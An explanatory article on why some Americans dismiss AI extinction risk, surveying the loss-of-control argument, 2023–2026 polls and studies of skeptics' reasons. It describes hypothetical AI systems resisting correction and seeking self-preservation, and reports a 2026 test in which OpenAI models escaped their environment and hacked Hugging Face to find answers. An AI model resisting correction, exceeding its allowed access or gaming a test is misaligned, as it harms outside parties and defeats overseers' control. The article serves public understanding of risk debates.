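# Public skepticism about AI risk: the part played by unfamiliarity and by views of its advocates

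## What does it mean to dismiss AI risk?

Public skepticism about AI risk means that many people doubt or reject warnings that advanced artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe. AI risk here means the possibility of a disaster on the largest scale, up to human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Biased hiring software, lost jobs and faked videos are harms too, but people argue about them separately. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". Hundreds of AI scientists and other public figures signed it, as did the heads of the leading AI companies.

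Many people were unmoved by warnings about AI risk. A common explanation, especially among those who give the warnings, is that skeptics know little about the technology or the arguments and judge the warnings by the people who deliver them. Those people include technology executives with products to sell. They also include the rationalists, an online community that grew up around the writings of Eliezer Yudkowsky and the forum LessWrong, and the effective altruists, who look for the most effective ways to do good and fund much of the work on AI risk.

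Unfamiliarity and views of advocates could each contribute to skepticism about AI risk without the other. Polls and commentators put several different attitudes under one label, so before checking either explanation, it helps to know what people are rejecting and whether they are rejecting it at all. Most of the polls and experiments are American, and their results may not apply to other countries.

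### The argument in outline

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) describes two routes to disaster. People might cause it, for instance by using AI to design a pathogen, or an AI system might cause it in pursuit of a goal of its own, the scenario that dominates the literature. The rough outline below of the case for worrying about the second route combines the paper's version with *Loss of control*, a guide from 80,000 Hours, a careers nonprofit that urges people to work on the problem.

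1. Companies are trying to build AI systems that outperform people at most mental work and can pursue a goal for months on end. Such systems would be worth a great deal of money, so if they are feasible, somebody will probably build them.
2. Nobody knows how to give a system exactly the goal its makers intend. Developers reward good behavior in training and hope that the right aim comes out. One AI, trained to win a simple video game race, had always seen a shiny coin along the way. When the coin appeared off the shortest route, the AI veered towards it and sometimes lost.
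3. Almost any long-term goal gives a system reason to stay switched on, to keep its goal from changing and to gather money, computers and influence. The technical name for this is instrumental convergence. It requires no hatred of humans.
4. When people notice that something is wrong and try to correct the system, it therefore has reason to resist. If it plans, persuades and writes code far better than they do, it may win.
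5. Companies and governments may put such a system to work anyway, because it behaved well in tests or because a rival is about to release its own.

Parts of this have begun to happen on a small scale. In 2026, during an internal test, OpenAI models broke out of their closed environment and hacked into another company, Hugging Face, to look for the answers. But 80,000 Hours, which has reason to make the case look strong, grants that there is not yet substantial evidence of systems with coherent, open-ended long-term goals, or of systems that systematically try to undermine human control. The claim that a system would resist correction and win is still a prediction, and someone who knows the evidence well can doubt that claim.

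How much doubt is reasonable depends partly on how probabilities combine. Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) splits a similar argument into six premises, all of which must hold for a catastrophe to follow by 2070. Someone who gives each premise an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, arrives at about a 26% chance of catastrophe. At 60% each, the result is less than 5%. Two people who differ modestly on every premise can therefore reach very different estimates. Carlsmith first estimated 5% and later moved above 10%. The researchers he recruited in 2021 to review the argument gave figures from 0.00002% to more than 77%.

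Michael Shermer, the founder of the Skeptics Society, objects that a doomsday story with many ifs fails if any one of them fails. The usual reply is that there are many separate paths to a dangerous AI, and blocking one leaves the others open. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021) gives several versions of this reply. Both points are sound but limited. Which matters more depends on how many independent paths there are, and nobody has a good way to count them.

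### Four attitudes under one label

To *dismiss* AI risk is to reject it without having engaged with the arguments for it. For example, a man reads a headline about AI and extinction, thinks of *The Terminator*, laughs and turns the page. He may well be right, but this is still dismissal, because the term only describes how he reached his view.

*Informed skepticism* is doubting or rejecting AI risk after engaging with the arguments. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought 11 skeptics, most of them forecasters with outstanding records, into a structured debate with 11 people worried about AI risk. The worried group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the skeptics at 0.12%. The journalist Dylan Matthews, who covered the project, concluded that lack of information could not explain the disagreement, because if it did, so much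 exposure to the other side would have changed people's views more.

Some people also believe in the risk but give it *low salience*, meaning that they rank it low among their concerns. A nurse might tell a pollster that AI could well wipe out humanity one day, but name the rent when asked what worries her. Even specialists can believe in the risk without considering it pressing. When Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI professionals and graduate students, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. In the same survey, 42% agreed that artificial general intelligence, which Field defined as AI better at science than the best human scientists, is too far away to be worth worrying about. If the same people answered both questions, at least 19% of them agreed with both statements.

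Some people have *no opinion*. A retired bus driver who has never thought about AI risk picks "somewhat unlikely" because the pollster seems to want an answer. In the data, his answer looks the same as that of one of the forecasters who spent weeks on the question.

*AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023) instead separates "denialism", which refuses to accept that AI is dangerous at all, from "skepticism", which accepts some danger but doubts its extent. This sorts people mainly by their conclusion, so it is poorly suited to studying whether ignorance produces disbelief. A careful reader who concludes there is no danger counts as a denialist, while someone who has read nothing and casually allows that there might be a little danger counts as a skeptic. Sorting by engagement is also difficult, because engagement comes in degrees and no one can say exactly how many articles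 it takes to turn a dismissal into an informed view.

### What an objection can aim at

An objection to the content of the argument denies one of its steps. *Why They Disagree* (2025) reconstructs two such objections from the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. He argues that claims about AI catastrophe are impossible to test, and that they are inconsistent because they describe a machine clever enough to destroy the world but stupid enough to follow a rule blindly into disaster. The psychologist Steven Pinker imagines an all-powerful Doomsday Computer and answers, "don't build one". Swoboda and colleagues accept that people will have chances to stop, but doubt that chances arising after a superintelligence exists would be worth much, because people would then have to outmaneuver something better at planning than they are.

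People who object on grounds of *priority* accept the risk, or set the question aside, and argue that other problems deserve the attention. The best-known version of this objection is that talk of extinction distracts from harms AI does now, such as misinformation and invasions of privacy. Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct this as a causal claim that the talk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy discussions, and draws legislators' attention to hypothetical future systems. They find little evidence for it and point out that politicians have kept dealing with present harms. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed bills on deepfakes, and the Biden administration's executive order on AI addressed bias and fraud. One co-author, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, so he has a stake in the conclusion. Even if the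 distraction is real, it would not follow that AI is safe, and a person can accept every step of the argument for AI risk and still hold the priority objection.

An objection to the people who warn about AI risk doesn't address their argument. Timnit Gebru, an AI researcher and a prominent critic of the field, has questioned the credibility of those who praise AI's potential one day and warn of its dangers the next. Others say that many safety researchers can't judge the risk because they don't write code.

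In practice, people mix the three. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, told *El País* in 2024 that the extinction claim was very unlikely and speculative, and that it took the focus away from more important things. A poll that allows one reason per person would record only one of these objections.

Two catalogues of the objections show how little of the written debate is about the people making the arguments. One, by Yampolskiy, lists about three dozen objections in six groups: priorities, technical matters, safety research, ethics, bias, and miscellaneous. The technical group is by far the largest and includes "superintelligence is impossible" and "we can always just turn it off". The complaint about non-coders is listed under bias. The blunter charge that AI risk researchers are crazy or conspiracy theorists, "so they are wrong", appears only in a list he leaves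 for future work. He also notes that some people dismiss the risk because they trust a source, citing a brilliant person who isn't worried as proof that there is no problem.

The *Taxonomy of AI-risk counterarguments*, a post on the rationalists' own forum, sorts objections by what they claim: superintelligence will never arrive, it couldn't take over, it wouldn't want to, people will solve the problem in time, or a takeover would be a good thing. Objections about the people who warn of AI risk are a small part of the first category, under "outside view". One is that the idea is "weird", sounds like fiction, and comes from people whom others associate with "non-credible groups". Another is that these people have ulterior motives: companies want hype or favorable regulation, researchers want funding, and some believers have a psychological need for an apocalypse.

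That is an odd place to file them, since a speaker's motives have no bearing on whether a machine can outthink a human. Still, the list usefully separates them from the technical objections, and they could be divided further. Weirdness is a property of the claim, since a listener could find it weird without knowing who made it. Belonging to a non-credible group and having an ulterior motive are properties of the speaker, though even a speaker whom everyone considers competent can have an ulterior motive.

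Neither catalogue includes a count of how many people hold each objection, and both come from people associated with warnings about AI risk. Yampolskiy has put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99%, and he presents most of the objections he lists as errors to correct.

### Four things called familiarity

People who say that skeptics are "unfamiliar with AI" may mean that skeptics don't use it, don't rate themselves as knowledgeable about it, don't know what it can do, or haven't encountered the arguments about risk. Someone can be unfamiliar in any combination of these ways. For example, an accountant who has a chatbot draft her letters every morning may not know what else AI can do, and may never have heard the arguments about risk. Each kind of familiarity could also affect opinion differently. Daily use might reassure the accountant because she sees the tool make mistakes,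 or unsettle her because she sees it improve.

Field's survey shows a gap of this kind among specialists. Every respondent had more than a passing acquaintance with machine learning algorithms, but 63% had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the idea behind step 3 above. These figures are self-ratings, not test results, and people can misjudge what they know. They also depend on familiarity with the term as well as the idea. Of all respondents, 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation and control would emerge in sufficiently advanced AI, so a fair number must have accepted the idea, or something close to it, without knowing the term well.

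### Two hypotheses and how to test them

The *unfamiliarity hypothesis* holds that people dismiss AI risk because they know too little about it. Yampolskiy states a very strong version. To him, education seems to be the only remedy for denial, and he thinks it is difficult for an intelligent person to study the best literature and remain unconvinced.

If unfamiliarity with the arguments makes people dismiss AI risk, those who know the arguments least should reject them most, even after researchers control for age, education and politics. Teaching the arguments to randomly chosen people should reduce rejection. Skeptics should mostly give reasons to which the literature has a standard reply, such as that we could pull the plug on a dangerous AI. If unfamiliarity isn't the cause, well-informed people should be about as skeptical as everyone else, and a clear explanation should change few minds.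 A correlation between knowledge and worry can't settle the question alone, because people who are already frightened have more reason to read about AI risk.

Ignorance could just as easily produce alarm as dismissal. Yampolskiy himself complains that anyone who has seen *The Terminator* feels qualified to join the discussion "on either side", and Field warns that undue alarmism also does harm. If knowing little makes some people dismiss the risk and others panic, uninformed people could be as worried on average as well-informed people, and comparing only the averages would show no effect. Better signs of an effect would be a wider spread of answers among people who know little, and answers that change with the wording of the question.

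The *messenger hypothesis* holds that people dismiss a warning because they dislike the messenger, meaning the person or group they believe it comes from. If a reader believes that the whole idea comes from Elon Musk, then Musk is the messenger for that reader, whoever wrote the article. If the hypothesis is right, people should reject an identical warning more often under a disliked name than under a respected one or none, and rejection should be common among people who can name the messenger and strongly dislike them. It would count against the hypothesis if changing the name made no difference, or if most skeptics had never heard of the advocates they supposedly resent. Here too, causation could run the other way, since someone who finds a claim absurd will tend to think less of whoever makes it.

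The two hypotheses are harder to combine than the common explanation suggests. To reject a warning because rationalists give it, a person has to know who the rationalists are, and people who know that have probably met the arguments too. But almost everyone has an opinion of some company heads, and a listener with no time to consider the arguments may rely on that opinion instead. In that case, ignorance of the arguments would strengthen the effect of disliking the speaker, and experiments should find that the name on the warning matters most to the people who know least.

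## How many people dismiss AI risk?

Only a minority of people in the United States now dismiss AI risk. In two polls from September 2026, between a fifth and a quarter of adults saw little or no danger to humanity from AI. Other polls give very different figures, partly because opinion has changed since 2023 and partly because small differences in wording affect the answers. A much larger group accepts the danger than dismisses it, but ranks it below other concerns.

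### The polls of September 2026

In September 2026, a researcher left Anthropic in protest and the heads of several AI companies called for a slowdown. Pollsters soon asked the public what it thought.

The highest figure for concern comes from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national poll of adults published on September 30. Of those who answered, 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival, 73% in all. Another 14% were not so concerned, and 11% were not concerned at all. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, quotes the question, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?", and concludes that most Americans believe there is such a risk. That is a fair reading, but someone who thinks a disaster very unlikely can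 still be somewhat concerned that it "could potentially" happen.

The question also doesn't specify how AI might threaten survival. When Quinnipiac asked which worried people more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents. So some of the 73% were probably thinking of terrorists using AI rather than AI that resists correction.

For a poll commissioned by the news site Politico, the London firm Public First surveyed 2,064 adults online from September 13 to 15 about the risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity. According to Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026), 22% saw a very small risk or none. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 17% said it was "almost certain" that advanced AI could do so, 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate. Those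 three groups add up to 63%, which news reports rounded up to two-thirds. The remaining 15% or so gave none of these answers.

CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (September 18, 2026) covered a concern closer to the loss-of-control argument. Most Americans in the poll worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. They also wanted to slow AI development, not stop it.

In October, the Associated Press and the research center NORC asked about speed and control instead of extinction. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that 64% thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the pace was about right and 8% thought it was too slow. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. People can want that for ordinary reasons, so the answer is weak evidence about their views on extinction,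 but it does suggest that few Americans dismiss the idea of losing control of AI as silly.

### How opinion has moved since 2023

Since 2023, the polling company YouGov has repeatedly asked Americans how concerned they are, if at all, that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth". Of the 20,810 American adults it asked in 2023, 19% were very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned, or 46% together. YouGov's *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023) gives results for 1,989 adults on November 20, 2023. If these are listed in the question's usual order, from most to least concerned, 43% were concerned, 47% were not concerned and 11% were unsure.

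Concern then fell. In a YouGov poll of 1,110 adults taken from November 27 to December 3, 2024, 36% were concerned, according to MarketingProfs, a publisher for marketers. YouGov (2025) found that concern had risen again since March.

Gallup (2026), in its research with Bentley University, also found a dip on a broader question. The share of Americans who think AI does more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026. So some of the public had been worried and had calmed down, and the skeptics of late 2024 were not simply people who had yet to hear about AI.

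Pew Research Center's series goes back further, to 2021. Pew asks whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. The results below are from Pew's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), and the latest come from a survey of 3,488 adults on June 22–28, 2026.

| Year | More concerned | Equally both | More excited |
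|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

Almost all of the rise came between 2022 and 2023, as ChatGPT became popular. Pew's 2021 question used slightly different wording, "artificial intelligence computer programs", and began with a short definition, but the jump came after Pew had changed the question, so the wording can't explain it.

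The overall share of adults who are more concerned than excited about AI has stayed flat since 2023, but the trend differs by age. The share rose from 42% in 2023 to 55% in 2026 among adults under 30, and fell from 59% to 47% among those aged 50 to 64.

Pew asked about AI in daily life, so the answers reveal little about people's views on extinction. In the same survey, 71% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years, and many of those who were concerned may have been thinking of that. Someone who is "equally concerned and excited" could be convinced of AI risk and also hope for new medicines. The series is useful for tracking the general mood, but the 9% who are mainly excited can't be taken as the share who dismiss AI risk, or the 52% who are mainly concerned as the share who accept it.

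Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) found that half of Americans said they were worried about AI. The share who said they were angry about it rose from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in August 2026.

### A gap opens between liberals and conservatives

In 2023, similar shares of liberals (42%) and conservatives (45%) were concerned that AI would end humanity, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. By 2026, the share had risen to 61% among liberals but was almost unchanged among conservatives, at 44%.

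If people dismissed AI risk mainly because they had never heard of it, three years of heavy news coverage should have raised concern among conservatives too, unless very little of that coverage reached them. Something else must have kept concern flat among conservatives or raised it among liberals. Politics is an obvious candidate, since President Trump has played down the danger and promoted AI as an economic priority. But the trend alone can't show whether liberals were reacting to Trump, to the technology or to what they read about it.

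The size of the political gap varies a great deal from poll to poll:

- The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania asked 1,320 adults in June and July 2026 whether AI would be good or bad for the country over ten years. In Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 41% of Democrats and 36% of Republicans expected a negative impact.
- In Pew's June survey, 56% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans were more concerned than excited, as Roser reports.
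- In the Politico poll, 70% of people who had voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 and 60% of Trump voters saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity.
- In the Associated Press poll, about three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast.
- In a poll on September 18–21, described in YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly*, 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious.

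The partisan gap is small when people are asked whether AI is worrying at all, but large when they are asked how serious the problem is or whether companies are moving too fast. Later polls also tend to show larger gaps, so timing may partly explain the difference. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's report on its spring survey, Matt Levendusky, a political scientist there, still called the lack of polarization "particularly striking".

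Dismissal is more common on the right, but even there it was not the majority view in the September poll. Most Trump voters saw at least a moderate risk to humanity, despite the president's position.

### How the wording changes the answer

One pollster finds 73% and another 27%. Most of the difference probably comes from the questions they asked, because opinion did not move enough in 2026 to explain it.

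People can be very concerned about an outcome they think is unlikely. Someone who thinks there is a 5% chance that AI will wipe out humanity would have good reason to tell Quinnipiac that she is very concerned, because that is a dreadful chance of losing everything. She would also have good reason to tell another pollster that extinction isn't likely. In an early summer poll by the magazine The Argument, 27% of voters said AI was likely to cause human extinction. That result and Quinnipiac's 73% could both be accurate, although the noisy September between the two polls may explain some of the gap.

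The verb in the question also matters. Quinnipiac asked how concerned people were about what AI "could potentially" do, while YouGov asks how concerned they are about what it "will" do. YouGov's wording describes a much more definite event, and fewer people in its polls say they are concerned.

*Many people choose the middle answer.* Roser points out that 37% of Pew's respondents took the middle option. Politico's scale also had a middle option, "moderate" risk, which 26% chose. The share of Politico's respondents who believed in the risk is 63% with that group included and 37% without it, and even that 37% is well above the 22% who saw little or no risk.

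Rethink Priorities, a research group with roots in effective altruism, asked Americans how likely AI was to cause extinction by 2100. The most common answer was about 1%, but the median was about 15%. That median is closer to the 20% given by the worried forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's debate than to the 0.12% given by the skeptics. But it may overstate the public's concern, because people who rarely use probabilities may write 15% when they mean "probably not".

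*Naming AI may raise concern.* In March 2026, YouGov asked about "a technology" rather than AI ending the human race, and 41% were concerned while 45% were not. AI is a technology, so the broader question should produce at least as much concern. Yet 46% of Democrats were concerned about "a technology", compared with 61% of liberals who were concerned about AI when YouGov asked that year. Democrats and liberals are not quite the same people, and the two polls may have been months apart. Still, a likely reason for the gap is that "AI" brings several particular disasters to mind, unlike "a technology".

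Since December 2022, the Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit that tries to raise awareness of extinction risks, has tested whether people think of AI when no pollster mentions it. It asks people to list, from most to least probable, three events that "could potentially cause human extinction within the next 100 years". It counts anyone who writes AI, robots or computers as aware of AI risk, but not someone who writes only "technology". The share counted as aware rose from 7% in December 2022 to 12% in April 2023, 15% in April 2024, 24% in December 2025 and 34% in the latest survey, from 2026 (Existential Risk Observatory, *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*).

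Each survey had only 300 participants, recruited through Prolific, a website where people sign up for studies. In a sample that size, chance alone can move a figure by about five points in either direction. The Observatory calls its method rough, notes that some participants didn't take the questions seriously, and doesn't consider the 34% very meaningful by itself. But a rise from 7% to 34% is far too large to be sampling noise, and the method stayed the same.

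People who leave AI off the Observatory's list of three haven't necessarily dismissed it, since they may have filled the list with older fears. In August 2025, YouGov gave 1,128 citizens a ready-made list and let them choose up to three likely causes of extinction; 55% picked nuclear war, 34% climate change and 26% a pandemic (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). Someone who gave those three answers to the Observatory would count as unaware of AI risk, even if AI was fourth on their mind. Naming AI also doesn't mean that a person expects the disaster. The Observatory's open question measures only what comes to mind, and about two-thirds of participants don't put AI in their top three.

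Poll results depend on sampling as well as wording. Roser excludes opt-in panels, which anyone can join, because their results can be badly wrong. In one such poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. When Pew put the same question to a randomly recruited panel, 3% did. YouGov and Prolific both rely on volunteers, so the percentages they report are less reliable than the changes over time. But Quinnipiac, which calls random telephone numbers, found more concern than YouGov did, so the concern isn't confined to online volunteers.

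### Believing it and ranking something else first

Voters can give alarmed answers to all of these polls and still choose a candidate based on other issues, such as rent. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes the best measure of this so far, a survey by The Argument of 3,008 registered voters between May 29 and June 3, 2026. While 27% thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, only 6% named AI as one of their two top issues. A quarter of all respondents thought extinction was likely but did not name AI as a top issue.

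Thinking extinction likely was only weakly connected to ranking AI as a top issue. Although 27% of voters thought extinction likely, 25% thought so without ranking AI among their top two issues, so only about 2% did both. More than nine in ten of those who thought extinction likely put two other issues first. Of the 6% who did rank AI, about two-thirds didn't think extinction likely, so they presumably cared about jobs, data centers or something else.

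Jain, who directs The Argument's political data, thinks people can expect AI to end humanity and still worry more about something else because the danger stays theoretical until they see effects in their own lives. He compares it to abortion. Polls showed that ending *Roe v. Wade* was unpopular before the Supreme Court did it, but it was hard to tell from the polls how much it would hurt Republicans in 2022. His colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs worries that AI will become a major issue only after a crisis.

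Other explanations fit the same numbers. Some of the 27% may have told a pollster "likely" without believing it enough to affect what they do. Others may feel helpless. Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver from Minnesota, told the Associated Press that his main concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks. He then brought up *The Terminator* and said he didn't know where AI was going to land and had no way to control it. If a voter thinks no politician can do anything about AI either, he has little reason to list it as a political issue.

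The "don't care" in Jain's title therefore overstates the data. People who believe in the risk don't treat it as urgent, but they may still care about it, since voters could name only two issues and a person can care a good deal about a third. Support for action is also high when pollsters ask about it directly. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86% favored requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development.

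Jain may be right that events create urgency, though the evidence so far is slight. The Existential Risk Observatory's figure rose by ten points during 2026, and its author suspects the cause was the summer's news about AI systems escaping control. But it takes much less concern to think of AI as a possible cause of extinction than to vote on the issue.

### Figures from Britain

British polls suggest much the same but are harder to compare. In September 2026, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reported growing worry after a week of warnings much like those in the American news. Earlier that year, YouGov had an AI interviewer ask British residents open-ended questions about AI. Respondents raised concerns about misuse and online harms, such as fraud and deepfakes, in 32% of the interviews, and about ethics, fairness and social impact in 26%.

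When Britons answered in their own words, they brought up things that people do with AI, much as Quinnipiac's respondents worried more about human misuse than about autonomous agents. We can't tell from the interviews how many Britons reject AI risk, because someone who complains about scams may also expect a catastrophe. The American proportions may not hold in Britain, and they are even less likely to hold in countries where people view AI more favorably.

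### How large is the dismissive minority?

The following table shows the share of Americans on the skeptical side of each question.

| Source | Date | Answer | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov | Nov. 2023 | Not concerned that AI will end the human race | 47% |
| YouGov | March 2026 | Not concerned that "a technology" will | 45% |
| Jain | May–June 2026 | Did not call extinction from AI likely | 73% |
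| Landymore, on the Politico poll | Sept. 2026 | Very small risk or none | 22% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Sept. 2026 | Not so concerned, or not at all, about human survival | 25% |
| Existential Risk Observatory | 2026 | Did not name AI among three possible causes of extinction | 66% |

The two September polls are the best guide to how many people currently reject AI risk. They used different methods and questions, and their results were three points apart. The 73% in The Argument's poll includes people who were unsure or who thought extinction unlikely but possible, and the 66% includes people who had thought of something else. Quinnipiac's 11% who were "not concerned at all" are probably the firmest skeptics.

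Not all of the 22% to 25% dismiss AI risk in the strict sense, which requires that they haven't engaged with the arguments. No pollster asked whether they had. The group includes some informed skeptics, and it must also include people with no settled view, like the retired bus driver. Annenberg's figures give an idea of how loosely people hold such opinions. It interviewed more than 1,200 people twice, about four months apart, and the correlation between their first and second answers about AI's effect on the country was 0.64, where 1 would mean the answers lined up perfectly. Many people changed their answers even though the national totals hardly moved.

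Many more people now are concerned about AI risk but give it low priority than dismiss it. If 73% of adults were concerned about human survival in September and only 6% ranked AI among their top two issues, as in June, then at least 67% were concerned without giving it priority. September's news may well have raised the 6%, but even if it had tripled to 18%, at least 55% would still have been concerned without giving AI priority. That is more than twice the 22% to 25% who see little or no risk. The two groups are about equal only if the first is limited to the 25% of voters who thought extinction likely but didn't rank AI among their top issues.

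## What reasons do people give, and what produces them?

Americans who reject AI risk usually say that other dangers are bigger or that AI isn't capable of much, and they hardly ever mention the people who warn of it. The main evidence is Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, published in August 2023, less than three months after the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction.

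The statement places the risk from AI "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". Rethink Priorities showed it to 1,101 American adults on Prolific and asked them to explain briefly why they agreed or disagreed. Of these, 342 disagreed, and two researchers sorted their comments by theme.

| Reason | Share of those who disagreed | One respondent's words |
|---|---|---|
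| Other priorities matter more | 36% | "It's not nuclear war bad" |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% | "The risk of extinction from A.I. is overblown" |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% | "It is unlikely to happen anytime soon" |
| Humans will stay in control | 8.8% | "It will only do as programed" |
| AI has benefits | 8.8% | "I think AI technology should be embraced" |
| AI is not capable of it | 5% | "I don't think that AI can have consciousness" |
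| The idea is science fiction | 2.9% | "these people watch a little too many sci fi movies" |
| AI has no body | 0.6% | "without a physical body" |

The shares add up to more than 100% because one comment could contain several reasons. They are also rough, because the sample was small, half of the people who disagreed were 30 or younger, and Rethink Priorities did not weight the answers to match the population.

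### Distrust of the advocates is missing

None of the eight themes is distrust of the people who warn about AI. Rethink Priorities listed even the point about AI's lack of a body, which only two people made, so it probably would have listed complaints about effective altruists or lab leaders' motives if a handful of people had made them. The closest is the remark about sci-fi movies, which mocks the people who worry as gullible but doesn't accuse them of anything worse.

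This is evidence against the simplest version of the messenger hypothesis, in which people knowingly reject the warning because they dislike its advocates. If that were common, several of the 342 should have said so. But the statement's text names no author or signatories, so a respondent who hadn't followed the news had no particular advocate to dislike.

People may also not know their own reasons. Suppose a man who detests Elon Musk hears him warn about AI and dismisses the warning as nonsense. Months later, he says in a survey that pandemics matter more. He believes this, but he no longer recognizes that his dislike of Musk shaped his view. Rethink Priorities warns that the comments may be rationalizations of this kind, and that some people would keep objecting even if someone answered their stated objection.

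People who know the advocates well also argue mainly about the content of their claims. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong used language models to analyze the reasoning of guests on Lex Fridman's podcast, many of them prominent in AI. On existential risk, optimists and pessimists differed mostly in their forecasts and their beliefs about cause and effect. The AI researchers Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, for example, both regard extinction as unacceptable and agree about what AI can do now, but they disagree about how fast it will improve and whether people could recover from a failure. The analysis covers only the reasoning guests expressed, though, and guests on a long technical podcast have good reason not to mention any personal dislikes.

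### Ranking other dangers higher

Many respondents objected to the statement's comparison of AI with pandemics and nuclear war. This was the most common reason given, and it arose partly from the wording of the question. Rethink Priorities points out that the word "alongside" in the statement is ambiguous. It could mean that AI is as important as nuclear war, that it belongs in roughly the same class, or only that it deserves some place on the list. Someone who rejects the first reading may accept the last, and may well support doing something about AI.

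Other respondents brought up dangers that the statement doesn't mention, above all climate change. Among those younger than the median age, 43.3% said other priorities mattered more, compared with 27.8% of the older half. Rethink Priorities hadn't set out to look for an age gap and wants a larger study to confirm it.

This objection may come from a considered ranking of priorities, which remains a reasonable basis for it. A person might think nuclear war is more likely than an AI catastrophe, or that a billion dollars would do more good if spent on cutting emissions. Nothing that has happened since 2023 refutes either view. To hold up, such a ranking needs some estimate of how likely each disaster is, how bad it would be and how much extra effort would help. The comments rarely included such estimates, but Rethink Priorities had asked for brief comments.

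Familiar dangers may also feel bigger. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) appeals to the self-reference effect, people's tendency to engage with and remember information better when it relates to their own lives. Everyone surveyed in 2023 had lived through a pandemic but not an AI takeover. This explanation is plausible, but the research behind it concerns memory and attention, and the paper itself extends it to how people rank catastrophes. The researchers also have an interest in the matter, as they want to mobilize the public on AI and are looking for messages that work.

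Respondents who mentioned AI's benefits often weighed them against its harms in a similar way. Some expected the good to outweigh the harm. One accepted that AI was dangerous and needed control, like nuclear weapons, but thought it could improve daily life if people used it correctly. Others disliked the gloomy tone. One wrote that AI seemed more beneficial than harmful at the time, and that their answer would probably change if that balance did.

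### "Not yet"

About a fifth of those who disagreed said that AI wasn't a threat yet. One person couldn't get Siri, Apple's voice assistant, to transcribe text messages reliably and concluded that we weren't close. Another had written a research paper in 1984 about how AI would destroy humanity, and noted that we were still here 39 years later.

The second argument has some merit, because when people keep predicting a disaster that doesn't happen, the next prediction deserves less trust. The first respondent judged a whole technology by a single product that was already old in 2023. Both respondents expected the future to look much like the past they had seen, but the past is a poor guide when something grows exponentially, doubling at regular intervals.

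A number that doubles every three days grows 32-fold in 15 days. Someone who assumes it rises by the same amount every three days as it did in the first three expects it to grow only sixfold. Stango and Zinman (2009), in *Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance*, define exponential growth bias as the tendency to intuitively judge exponential growth as if it were linear. They found that households with more of this bias borrow more and save less.

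Psychologists studied the bias in a real emergency during the COVID-19 pandemic. For *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (2020), Lammers, Crusius and Gast asked Americans in March 2020 to estimate the number of cases on each of the previous five days. The participants' guesses rose in nearly a straight line. They guessed too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and underestimated the growth over the five days by 46%.

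In a second experiment, half of the participants first read three sentences explaining that many people make this mistake and that cases were doubling every three days. Their estimates improved, and they supported social distancing more than the other half did. In a third, everyone learned the doubling time and predicted the number of cases 15 days ahead, but some worked it out in three-day steps. Their final estimates were 173% higher, and they too supported restrictions more. Chance would produce differences in support that large roughly once in 40 or 50 tries, so the evidence is not overwhelming. *Boosting the Understanding and Approval of Anti‐Corona Measures*, a research note from Germany, also found that reducing the bias increased support for such measures.

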